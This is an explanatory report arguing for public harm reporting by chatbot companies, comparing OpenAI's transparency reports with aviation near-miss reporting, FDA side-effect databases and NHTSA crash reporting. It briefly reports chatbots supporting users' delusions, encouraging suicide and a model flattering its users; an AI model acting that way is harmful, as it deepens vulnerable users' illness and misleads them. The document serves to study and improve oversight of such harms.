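Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* for the Knight First Amendment Institute while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. For each kind of harmful output, they want chatbot companies to report how they define and detect it, how often users encountered it, how they enforce their rules and how well their safeguards work. They say the reports should cover people who use a chatbot to harm others, people who trust its wrong answers, and harmful output that nobody asked for.

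Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object that experts are expensive, that the figures will embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits, and that competitors will learn what people use chatbots for. They reply that companies already employ people to label conversations, and that software can narrow down what those people need to read. They also argue that a report requires only a small sample. A small random sample is enough for common failures, such as wrong medical answers, but would probably miss the rarest harms, which are often the most serious.

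Bommasani and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, tried to correct the weaknesses of social media reports. They propose that an outside party should decide what each report contains, that all companies should use the same format, and that companies should explain how they produced each statistic. They found that six major government policies left 57 of the 100 items in their template uncovered.

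Since then, AI companies seem to have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100 for openness, compared with 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. How people use the models and the effects of that use were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

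Scores from the index's two editions are also hard to compare, because both the questions and the group of companies changed. The drop from 58 to 40 therefore doesn't measure how much companies' behaviour changed. Some companies did stop disclosing facts they had previously published, which is better evidence of a decline. The big developers in the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

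OpenAI publishes regular counts where it has a legal duty to report. From January to June 2026, it sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation and received 146 government requests for users' content, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The page has no similar counts for suicide, delusion or planned violence.

OpenAI has also reported under the Digital Services Act since 2024, covering notices from users, its own enforcement and complaints against its decisions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the figures, which are easy to misread without it. OpenAI's "suspension" figures include warnings. If it takes two actions against one item, it counts both. It sorts notices by what the user alleged, even if reviewers later found a different violation or none.

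OpenAI's response times are more misleading. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median time for every subcategory and reports the median of those medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory received. Suppose one subcategory gets 1,000 notices with a median wait of 100 hours, while two others get ten notices each, with medians of two hours and one hour. OpenAI would report two hours, although about half of the notices waited 100 hours or more. The cover letter discloses the method, but the median response time across all notices would be simpler and more informative.

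The accuracy section of OpenAI's earlier *DSA Transparency Report*, for 2024, mentions a 42% improvement in an internal test that combines precision and recall, but doesn't give a figure for either. The Digital Services Act's reporting rule also doesn't require prevalence figures, so OpenAI can comply without saying how often ChatGPT gives harmful replies.

In September 2025, researchers from the campaign group CCDH used OpenAI's European form to report 20 harmful replies that ChatGPT had given to an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one answer in two weeks, which didn't identify the report it concerned. The test used a single account, so it can't establish how OpenAI treats most users. But if a company calculates its median response time only from notices it has dealt with, unanswered reports like these 19 wouldn't affect the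 figure.

### Where chatbots differ from social media

Chatbot conversations are private, so the European right to study public data is of little use to researchers studying them. Meta's prevalence figures, the most thoroughly audited measure in social media, have never covered private messages on Messenger and Instagram. To produce a similar measure, a chatbot company would need people to read a random sample of private conversations.

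Chats also have fewer witnesses. On Facebook, thousands of strangers may see a threatening post, and any of them can report it. In a chat, only the user can report a harmful reply, and that user may be a child, believe a delusion that the reply supports, or be planning a crime. A low number of user reports is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a social network.

The biggest difference is that the chatbot writes half of the conversation. A social network can remove a post before many people see it, which is why Meta counts views. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, and deleting it after that person has read it achieves little. The proactive rate also means much less for chatbots. Its closest equivalent would be the share of harmful replies that the company's software blocked before the user could read them.

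OpenAI's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act use categories designed for services that host what other people write. The reports can show that a user broke the rules, but the Act's standard counts have no obvious place for a reply in which ChatGPT encouraged the user to do so. Meta can partly blame its users for a high hate speech figure, but a chatbot company that publishes its rate of harmful replies is reporting on its own product. It therefore has more reason to want a low number, so people outside the company should label at least part of the sample of conversations used to calculate the rate.

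## Near-miss reporting in aviation

Pilots, like chatbot companies, have reasons to keep quiet about their failures, because a pilot can be fined or have their licence suspended for a mistake. American aviation authorities have spent 50 years persuading pilots to report anyway. Many of the reports describe near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The authorities set up the reporting system after a crash similar to one that another crew had narrowly escaped six weeks earlier.

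### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and went down to 1,800 feet too early. The plane hit Mount Weather, in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United crew made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently begun encouraging its crews to report safety problems anonymously, according to a NASA newsletter. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but that nobody had a system for passing such details to other airlines. United's programme therefore worked within the airline but could not help the TWA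 crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, started a national reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened a year later with FAA funding.

### How NASA handles a report

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. Suppose an airline pilot mishears an altitude, descends 1,000 feet too low and corrects the mistake before meeting another aircraft. She sends NASA a form describing what happened, with her name and contact details on a separate strip.

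An analyst first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA asks people not to send such reports and passes any it receives to the authorities with the sender's name attached. This pilot's report describes neither. The analyst can contact her with questions, after which NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as proof that she reported. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so it has no record of her name. Staff also delete anything else that could identify her or the other people involved. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as the FAA or an airport.

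The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the report or use it against her. It may still learn of the mistake in another way, for example from a controller. It can then find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the event involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of a rule in the past five years;
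- she sent the report within ten days of the mistake, or of the day she knew or should have known about it.

These conditions protect honest errors but not recklessness, and a pilot who waits to see whether anyone noticed the error may lose the protection. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 246 reports. A public database, searchable by topic, contains reports from 1988 onwards with names removed. It includes only the reports that NASA considers most useful, so it can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

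NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight, including most flying below 10,000 feet. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The number of reports depends on both how often things go wrong and how willing people are to report them. NASA once tried to measure how often things go wrong directly, by surveying pilots and other aviation workers. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, records that the project began in 1997 and was curtailed by NASA in January 2007, before the surveys became permanent. A similar survey of randomly chosen chatbot users would reach people who never complain and would not depend on the company's software.

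### What flight recorders add

Airlines also collect data from flights on which nobody reports anything. Recorders store details such as a plane's height, speed and collision warnings, and software searches them for signs of trouble. Many airlines send these data to a shared programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The MITRE Corporation, a third party, removes identifying details and combines the data. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board, lists more than 250 participants in 2024, including 45 airlines. The programme has recorder data from more than 32 million flights.

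Chat logs are more like these recordings than like pilots' reports. They exist whether or not anyone noticed a problem, and they include uneventful conversations, so a company can calculate how often problems occur. A flight recorder can show that a plane descended too early but often not why, so the pilot's account helps. A chat log contains the participants' own words, which makes it more informative about causes but also harder to anonymize.

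Airlines contribute data on condition that it stays confidential. An airline can compare its record with the combined record of the others, but passengers cannot use the data to compare airlines. Even the NTSB, which investigates crashes, may request data only about specific accidents and only with the approval of the programme's board, which must also review the data before the NTSB can publish it. A pool of chatbot data on these terms would help companies learn from one another's failures, but it would give parents no information for choosing a chatbot.

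### Do near misses predict disasters?

The idea that near misses predict serious accidents is older than airline safety data. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, wrote that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers later drew this as a pyramid, and many concluded that reducing the number of accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

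Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his ratio. A more serious problem is that small and large accidents often have different causes. BP's American refineries had falling injury rates in the years before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken those rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions and leaks. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, so they are a poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow with fuel.

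Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported in 2000 that large American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have lower passenger death rates. If the ratio of non-fatal incidents to fatal crashes were fixed, those airlines would be expected to have higher death rates. However, fatal crashes were so rare that the result may have been due to chance.

Chatbot conversations could follow the same pattern. In a hypothetical example, a company finds 300 borderline conversations for every harmful one, matching the ratio in Heinrich's pyramid.

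| Subject | Borderline conversations | Harmful conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play | 27,000 | 10 | 2,700 to 1 |
| Grand scientific discoveries | 3,000 | 90 | 33 to 1 |
| Total | 30,000 | 100 | 300 to 1 |

If the company halved both kinds of romantic conversation, its borderline total would fall by 45% but its harmful total by only 5%. The borderline total is therefore a poor measure of safety unless the company breaks it down by subject.

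Borderline chats also differ from near misses in a more basic way. The United and TWA crews made the same error, and only the outcome differed. The closest equivalent is a conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user's suicide and a friend happens to call in time, but that already counts as harmful, not borderline. In some borderline conversations, a distressed user gets a good reply, which is more like a collision alarm working properly. In others, such as the insurance clerk's short story, there may never have been any danger. No instrument can establish the clerk's intent the way radar can establish that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other.

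Borderline chats are therefore weaker warnings than aviation's near misses. They are still worth sharing with researchers, as Moore and colleagues proposed, but their number alone is a poor predictor of future harm.

### The close encounters near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. Several sets of records already documented close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport.

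| Source | What it recorded | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's public database, 1988 to 2024 | Reported close calls | 33 in all, about one a year |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines, 2020 to 2024 | Reported close calls | About 18 a year |
| Radar, 2018 to 2025 | Encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | 5.6 a month |
| Radar, October 2021 to December 2024 | Encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

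The last row adds up to 15,214 encounters. The aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically in only 85 of them. One crash therefore corresponds to either 15,214 near misses or 85, depending on the definition, which is another obstacle to finding a fixed ratio. Many of the 15,214 were probably routine, because controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, and the radar counts don't show when they had done so. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Price, the NTSB's head of safety data for the investigation, noted in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that successive estimates conflicted.

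One measure made the airport look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. According to the NTSB, it did so on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system doesn't give these instructions to a plane descending below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms. The collision happened at about 278 feet. Similarly, a chatbot company's software could miss a delusion that developed over three weeks if it judged messages one at a time.

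Controllers at the airport's tower had also noticed the danger. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress (Homendy, 2026), describes their further proposals in the following years. The FAA adopted none of them, and controllers remembered getting little explanation. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but it refused because "hotspots" was a term for places on the ground.

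The FAA's software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The agency's reviewers classified none as a near collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. The reviewers had mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Chatbot reviewers could make the same mistake if they checked only for violations of company policy, since a conversation can follow every rule and still be dangerous for the user.

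Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The Army did not routinely analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety. Radar later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Even a helicopter that kept to the 200-foot limit could pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

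This pattern was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. The FAA was watching hundreds of airports, and the airline that operated the jet reviewed the shared data every month and didn't see a heightened risk either. But this defends the FAA only for missing the pattern in the statistics, not for its response to the controllers, who had named the place and suggested a remedy. Price also reported that FAA air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, so having a confidential channel to NASA had not made it safe for them to speak up at work.

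The NTSB concluded that data from several sources had shown the risk before the crash, but that the people who could have reduced it had limited access to the data and made limited use of them. It also found that the FAA's air traffic branch had missed multiple opportunities to recognise the danger. In March 2025, about six weeks after the crash killed 67 people, the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. The controllers had been asking for this since the 2013 near miss.

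The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. It made 33 recommendations to the FAA in all after the crash near Reagan National Airport (DCA), and it judged 11 of the agency's replies unacceptable, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. In November 2026 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety data to spot new hazards or to check whether its remedies worked, according to Ryan's (2026) summary, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*. Some hazards around the airport remain, according to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*.

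### What would have to change for chatbots

Pilots usually know when they have made a mistake and why it was dangerous, and a waiver of penalties gives them a reason to report it because they have a licence to protect. Chatbot users may not recognise the harm, and a waiver gives them no reason to report because they have no licence to lose. They would need a simple form and a reply that addressed what they had written. OpenAI did not give Allan Brooks such a reply.

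Employees' position is more like the pilot's. The OpenAI staff who wanted to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker had seen the evidence and understood it. They would need protection from being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The fear among air traffic staff suggests this protection has to work inside the company too.

If the company itself does the reporting, the FAA's four conditions would fit badly. A company with 900 million users will break some rule every week, so it could never keep a clean record for five years. The ten-day limit would be more useful, particularly because it also runs from the day the reporter *should* have known. Otherwise, a company could keep its protection by not looking for harm. The FAA's waiver also excludes accidents and covers only the FAA's own penalties. A company with the same protection could still face lawsuits, which are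 a large part of the risk of being candid, and would have no protection for a conversation that ended in a death.

No organisation handles near-miss reports for chatbots as NASA does for aviation. Regulators and police can punish the people who report to them, and the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the AI companies. A neutral recipient would need public money, staff who understand both psychiatry and software, and a law to keep its files out of court. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, but removing a name would not make a long chat anonymous. The recipient would do better to read the logs in a secure room and send companies a written description of the hazard.

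Companies could still ignore those descriptions, as the FAA ignored its controllers. The recipient could make that harder by publishing its recommendations and grading the replies, as the NTSB does. If the recipient warned all chatbot companies that long conversations were weakening their safeguards, each company would have, say, 90 days to explain publicly what it had changed or why it had changed nothing.

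## Side-effect reports for medicines and medical devices

NASA persuades pilots to report by keeping their names confidential, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on compulsion. Makers of medicines and medical devices must report harm that may involve their products, and the public can search most of the reports. The FDA receives about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to tobacco. But for nearly two decades it withheld millions of device reports from the public, so its record helps to show whether it is enough for companies to report only to the regulator.

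### Who reports, and what a report means

If a patient starts a new antibiotic on Monday and has a severe rash by Thursday, her doctor may report this to the FDA, and so may the patient, a relative or a lawyer. Only the manufacturer has to report, according to *Hepatitis B Virus Reactivation and Mycobacterial Infections Associated With Ustekinumab*, a study that uses the FDA's drug reports. The FDA's database describes each event in terms from a standard medical dictionary, so an analyst can count rashes without guessing what each reporter meant. A database of chatbot harm would need a similar standard vocabulary, because one psychiatrist may write "grandiose delusion" where another writes "mania" and a mother writes "not himself".

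The rules for devices such as pacemakers are broader, requiring importers and some health facilities to report too, but not doctors' offices, according to Health Law Advisor, a legal blog. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report an event after learning of it, or five working days for certain high-risk events. Manufacturers, which report on their own products, send more than 95% of device reports, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

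In March 2026 the FDA began merging seven databases into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. Anyone can search it and chart the results. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers to do so and warns companies that these users may misread the data. The FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May. In July, however, The Capitol Forum still described the old device database, MAUDE, as receiving monthly updates (*Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data*, 2026).

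A side-effect report records someone's suspicion that a product caused harm. If a patient taking an antibiotic develops a rash, the cause may be the drug, but it may also be the infection or a new soap. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the FDA tells visitors to the database that a report does not by itself show that the product caused the event.

The same caution would apply to chatbots. Very roughly 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. Among 900 million ChatGPT users, that would be 225,000 people a year, even if ChatGPT caused none of the episodes. Psychiatrists could still truthfully report each case as a first psychotic episode in a ChatGPT user.

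### Finding a warning in the reports

To pick out the suspicions that deserve attention, analysts look for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

- a is the number of reports that link the product to the side effect.
- b is the number of reports that link the product to anything else.
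- c is the number of reports that link other products to the side effect.
- d is the number of reports that link other products to anything else.

In this invented example, the product is a chatbot and the side effect is delusions.

| | Delusions | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |

Delusions appear in 4% of the reports on the first chatbot and 1% of the reports on the others, so the PRR is 4. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* treats a result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, the 95% confidence interval lies above 1, and the chi-squared value, which tests whether chance could explain the difference, is at least 4. The example meets all four criteria, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 5.9 and a chi-squared value of about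 55.

This still doesn't mean that the first chatbot is four times as likely to cause delusions, because the PRR compares complaints with other complaints and ignores the number of users. Suppose the first chatbot has 40 million users and the others have 60 million between them. Both groups would have one report of delusions per million users. The PRR is 4 only because users of the other chatbots complain about four times as often about everything else. To compare risks, an analyst would need the number of users or, better, the hours they spent chatting, much as crash rates use miles driven.

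The ratio can also hide a real danger. If a billing fault brought 3,000 extra complaints about the first chatbot, delusions would fall to 1% of its reports and the PRR would drop to 1. If all chatbots caused delusions equally often, their PRRs would all tend to be about 1, because the formula compares each chatbot with the others. Analysts could look for a problem common to all chatbots by including reports on search engines or video games in the comparison.

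A high PRR is therefore a reason to investigate. *Uveitis in Patients with Inflammatory Bowel Disease* searched FDA reports for signals of an eye inflammation among users of seven drugs, then studied three of the drugs in nationwide insurance claims, which show how many patients took each drug, including those who stayed well. For a chatbot, investigators could start by reading the 40 reports and asking the users for their logs.

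The FDA tells the public about possible drug risks before it finishes investigating them. A 2007 law requires it to publish these potential signals every quarter, and the current list is on its page *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. The agency lists a drug when it sees a possible problem, but may later decide that the drug was not to blame. A regulator that received chatbot reports could publish a similar list, so that people would not have to interpret raw counts themselves.

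### Missing, prompted and duplicate reports

Many health professionals who see harm from medical devices never report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across such harm, but only about 17% had ever reported any. The surveys varied widely, so neither figure is precise. The share of events that go unreported may be larger than these figures suggest, because a nurse who saw ten events and reported one would count as having reported.

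Under-reporting can distort comparisons between products because it affects some more than others. *Visual Impairment Owing to Adverse Drug Reaction*, a British study, examined 17 cases of permanent sight loss that doctors suspected a medicine had caused. The national regulator was known to have received reports of both cases linked to amiodarone, a heart drug, but only one of the seven linked to ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug with well-established effects on the eyes. Going by these reports alone, amiodarone would have looked twice as harmful as ethambutol, although ethambutol had more than three times as many cases. Doctors may see little point in reporting a side effect that is already well known.

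Publicity can have the opposite effect by prompting more reports. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the inactive ingredients of the tablets it sold in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. The authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years. After alarming news coverage, they received more than 1,400 in 18 months (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, BMJ, 2009). Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but such a steep rise reflects the news coverage at least as much. In the chatbot example, a news story that prompted 40 more users to report delusions they had already had would raise the PRR from 4 to 7.7.

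Duplicates have a similar effect. A patient, his mother and his psychiatrist may all report the same breakdown. If the 40 reports of delusions described only 20 people, removing the extra reports would cut the PRR to 2.04, barely above the threshold. The eye inflammation study kept only the latest version of each case, but that works only when the reports share a case number, and a mother and a psychiatrist who report separately may get different ones.

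### The stapler reports that surgeons couldn't see

All these faults affect reports that people can at least examine. Douglas Kwazneski, an American surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched the FDA's public device database for similar failures and found nothing. But when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds said they had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

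*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a March 2019 KFF Health News investigation, revealed that the FDA had let makers of about 100 kinds of device report many injuries and malfunctions to an agency database hidden from the public. Makers still had to report deaths in the public database. In 2016, the public could see 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

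The exemption began in 2000 to save work. About 15 FDA staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, and a former official called the job "mind-numbing". The FDA therefore let some companies send a spreadsheet every three, six or twelve months instead. It published the list of exempt devices at first but later stopped. An FDA official defended the programme in 2019 as a way to handle problems that were already "well-known and well-documented with the FDA".

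That may have justified reviewing the reports in bulk, but it didn't justify hiding them, since the FDA could have published the spreadsheets. The problems were also much less well known outside the agency than inside it. Several engineers who specialised in device safety had never heard of the programme, and neither had Robert Califf, who ran the FDA from 2016 to 2017. A consultant to device makers told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors a product's public reports and leave out the rest.

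The day after the story appeared, the FDA announced a review of stapler safety. That May, according to Becker's Hospital Review, it disclosed that staplers had caused or been involved in more than 110,000 reported malfunctions and injuries from 2011 to 2018, over half of them hidden. In June it released 5.7 million hidden reports on all kinds of devices (Lupkin, 2019, *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database*). It also closed the programme, and in 2021 it tightened controls on staplers.

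The FDA had held the stapler reports for years without imposing those controls. Publicity probably hastened the change, though it may not have been the only cause. The FDA had withdrawn the staplers' exemption in February 2019, a month before the story, but by then the reporters had been requesting records for months. Publication also helps people in ways that a regulator acting alone cannot. A surgeon who knew that staplers often jammed could have kept a second one ready, whatever the FDA decided. The released reports still couldn't show whether staplers were more dangerous than stitching by hand, because nobody had compared them with the number of operations.

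A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in the product. After the medical device company Medtronic lost its exemption, its public reports of problems with surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. Anyone who didn't know about the exemption might have thought problems with the staples had become eleven times as common.

Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reports on a BMJ study which found that the FDA continued to allow summary reports after the 2019 release, through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of the summaries, the company identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, it wrongly stated that the summary covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

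For chatbots, a regulator could accept summaries of common, similar events and keep the conversations confidential, as long as it published the number of events in each summary and a list of every exemption. Having developers report only to the regulator would protect users' privacy no better, and it would leave parents and doctors as uninformed as Kwazneski was.

### Chatbots in psychiatric records

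Even a public database depends on somebody deciding to file a report. A 2025 BMJ editorial argued that regulators should also search data from routine medical care, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025). Psychiatrists in Denmark have tried searching such data for cases involving chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

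Researchers searched more than 10 million clinical notes on 53,974 patients who had used the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently and agreed that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of these patients had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots in ways that might help them, for example for company or to learn about their illness.

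The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total. OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence. Staff had not routinely asked about chatbots, so the study could find only cases that someone happened to record. The researchers also could not tell how the patients would have fared without a chatbot. Mentions of chatbots rose over the period, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributed part of the rise in potentially harmful cases to greater awareness among staff, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. Østergaard still thinks there are many more cases than the study found.

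A public record of AI incidents left out these cautions when it added the study. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-written entry, states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening illness and suicides. It also lists the whole study as one incident, so anyone counting entries would record one case, although the researchers found 38 possible ones.

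A larger American study found a lower rate. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that among 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026, researchers classed 28 (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Much of the gap comes from the studies' different definitions. The 11 Danish patients with delusions are 0.02% of the Danish total, much closer to the American figure.

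The chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the Vanderbilt cases, and rarely seemed to have started them. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, in May 2024. This timing suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed, but those months made up 57% of the study period, and chatbot use was growing throughout.

### What clinicians can and can't report

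The Vanderbilt researchers found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. A person can believe that ChatGPT is sending him messages without ever opening it. A clinician who reported every delusion that mentioned a chatbot would have doubled the count, but the company could check whether the patient had an account.

Patients may also say little about what they do online. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose psychosis had barely improved after six weeks of medication. His parents noticed he was becoming secretive, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' chatbot use, points out that other patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger often builds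 over days or weeks. One alarming screenshot therefore can't replace the conversation log.

Clinicians can ask patients about things a chat log may not show. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends asking which models a patient uses, how often and for what, and how this affects work and relationships. The patient in that case had also taken drugs, and the clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several influences. The chat log alone might have made the chatbot look like the main influence.

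| Person filing the report | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Diagnosis, medicines, drug use and later recovery | What the chatbot wrote |
| Relative | How the person changed, and when | Most of the conversation |
| Chatbot company | Both sides of the conversation, its dates and the model | Whether the user was already ill, or fell ill later |

Østergaard has asked clinicians to publish case reports, with patients' consent, when chatbot use seems to have caused or worsened delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. These reports are detailed, but they take a long time to write and tend to cover unusual patients. Moore and colleagues propose that companies share data on adverse events with public health authorities, which would give the authorities the conversations but often not the diagnosis.

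The FDA already has forms and staff for such reports. But its device rules cover products intended to diagnose or treat illness, so they usually don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot, even if people use it as a therapist. An FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, a much narrower group of products.

Whichever agency took the reports could follow the FDA by requiring companies to report and letting clinicians, users and relatives do so voluntarily. It would have to define when a company "learns" of an event. If every automated flag counted, the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week with signs of suicidal planning would alone generate more than 60 million reports a year, about ten times what the FDA receives for all its products. With that many reports, agency staff would soon want to grant an exemption like the one for staplers. A better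 trigger would be news of a serious outcome, such as a death or a hospital stay, whether it came from a complaint, a lawsuit or a clinician.

Each case could have a single number, which a clinician would give to the patient and the company. The company could then attach the chat log if the patient agreed, and a relative could use the same number instead of filing a duplicate report. A patient may refuse while still deluded, or delete the chats out of shame after recovering. The company should preserve the log as soon as it receives the number, so that the clinician can ask the patient again later.

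## Crash reports for automated vehicles

The FDA can't turn reports of side effects into rates unless it knows how many people took the drug. Similarly, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can't turn crash reports into rates without knowing how many miles the vehicles drove. One robotaxi company publishes its mileage, so outsiders can see how much that figure changes what they can conclude from its crash reports.

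### What companies must report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, like those in Waymo's robotaxis, are designed to do all the driving under some conditions. Driver-assistance systems, like Ford's BlueCruise, steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

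A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these results.

| Result | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle that needs towing | Within five days | No report |
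| Only property damage | The following month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

NHTSA chose a 30-second window before a crash to allow time for handing control to a person. The window also stops a company from leaving out a crash because its software switched off just before the impact. The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the claim.

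Each report gives the car's make and model, the month, the type of road, what the car hit and a written account of the crash. NHTSA removes personal information and publishes the reports every month. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can claim confidentiality for three of the public fields: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account.

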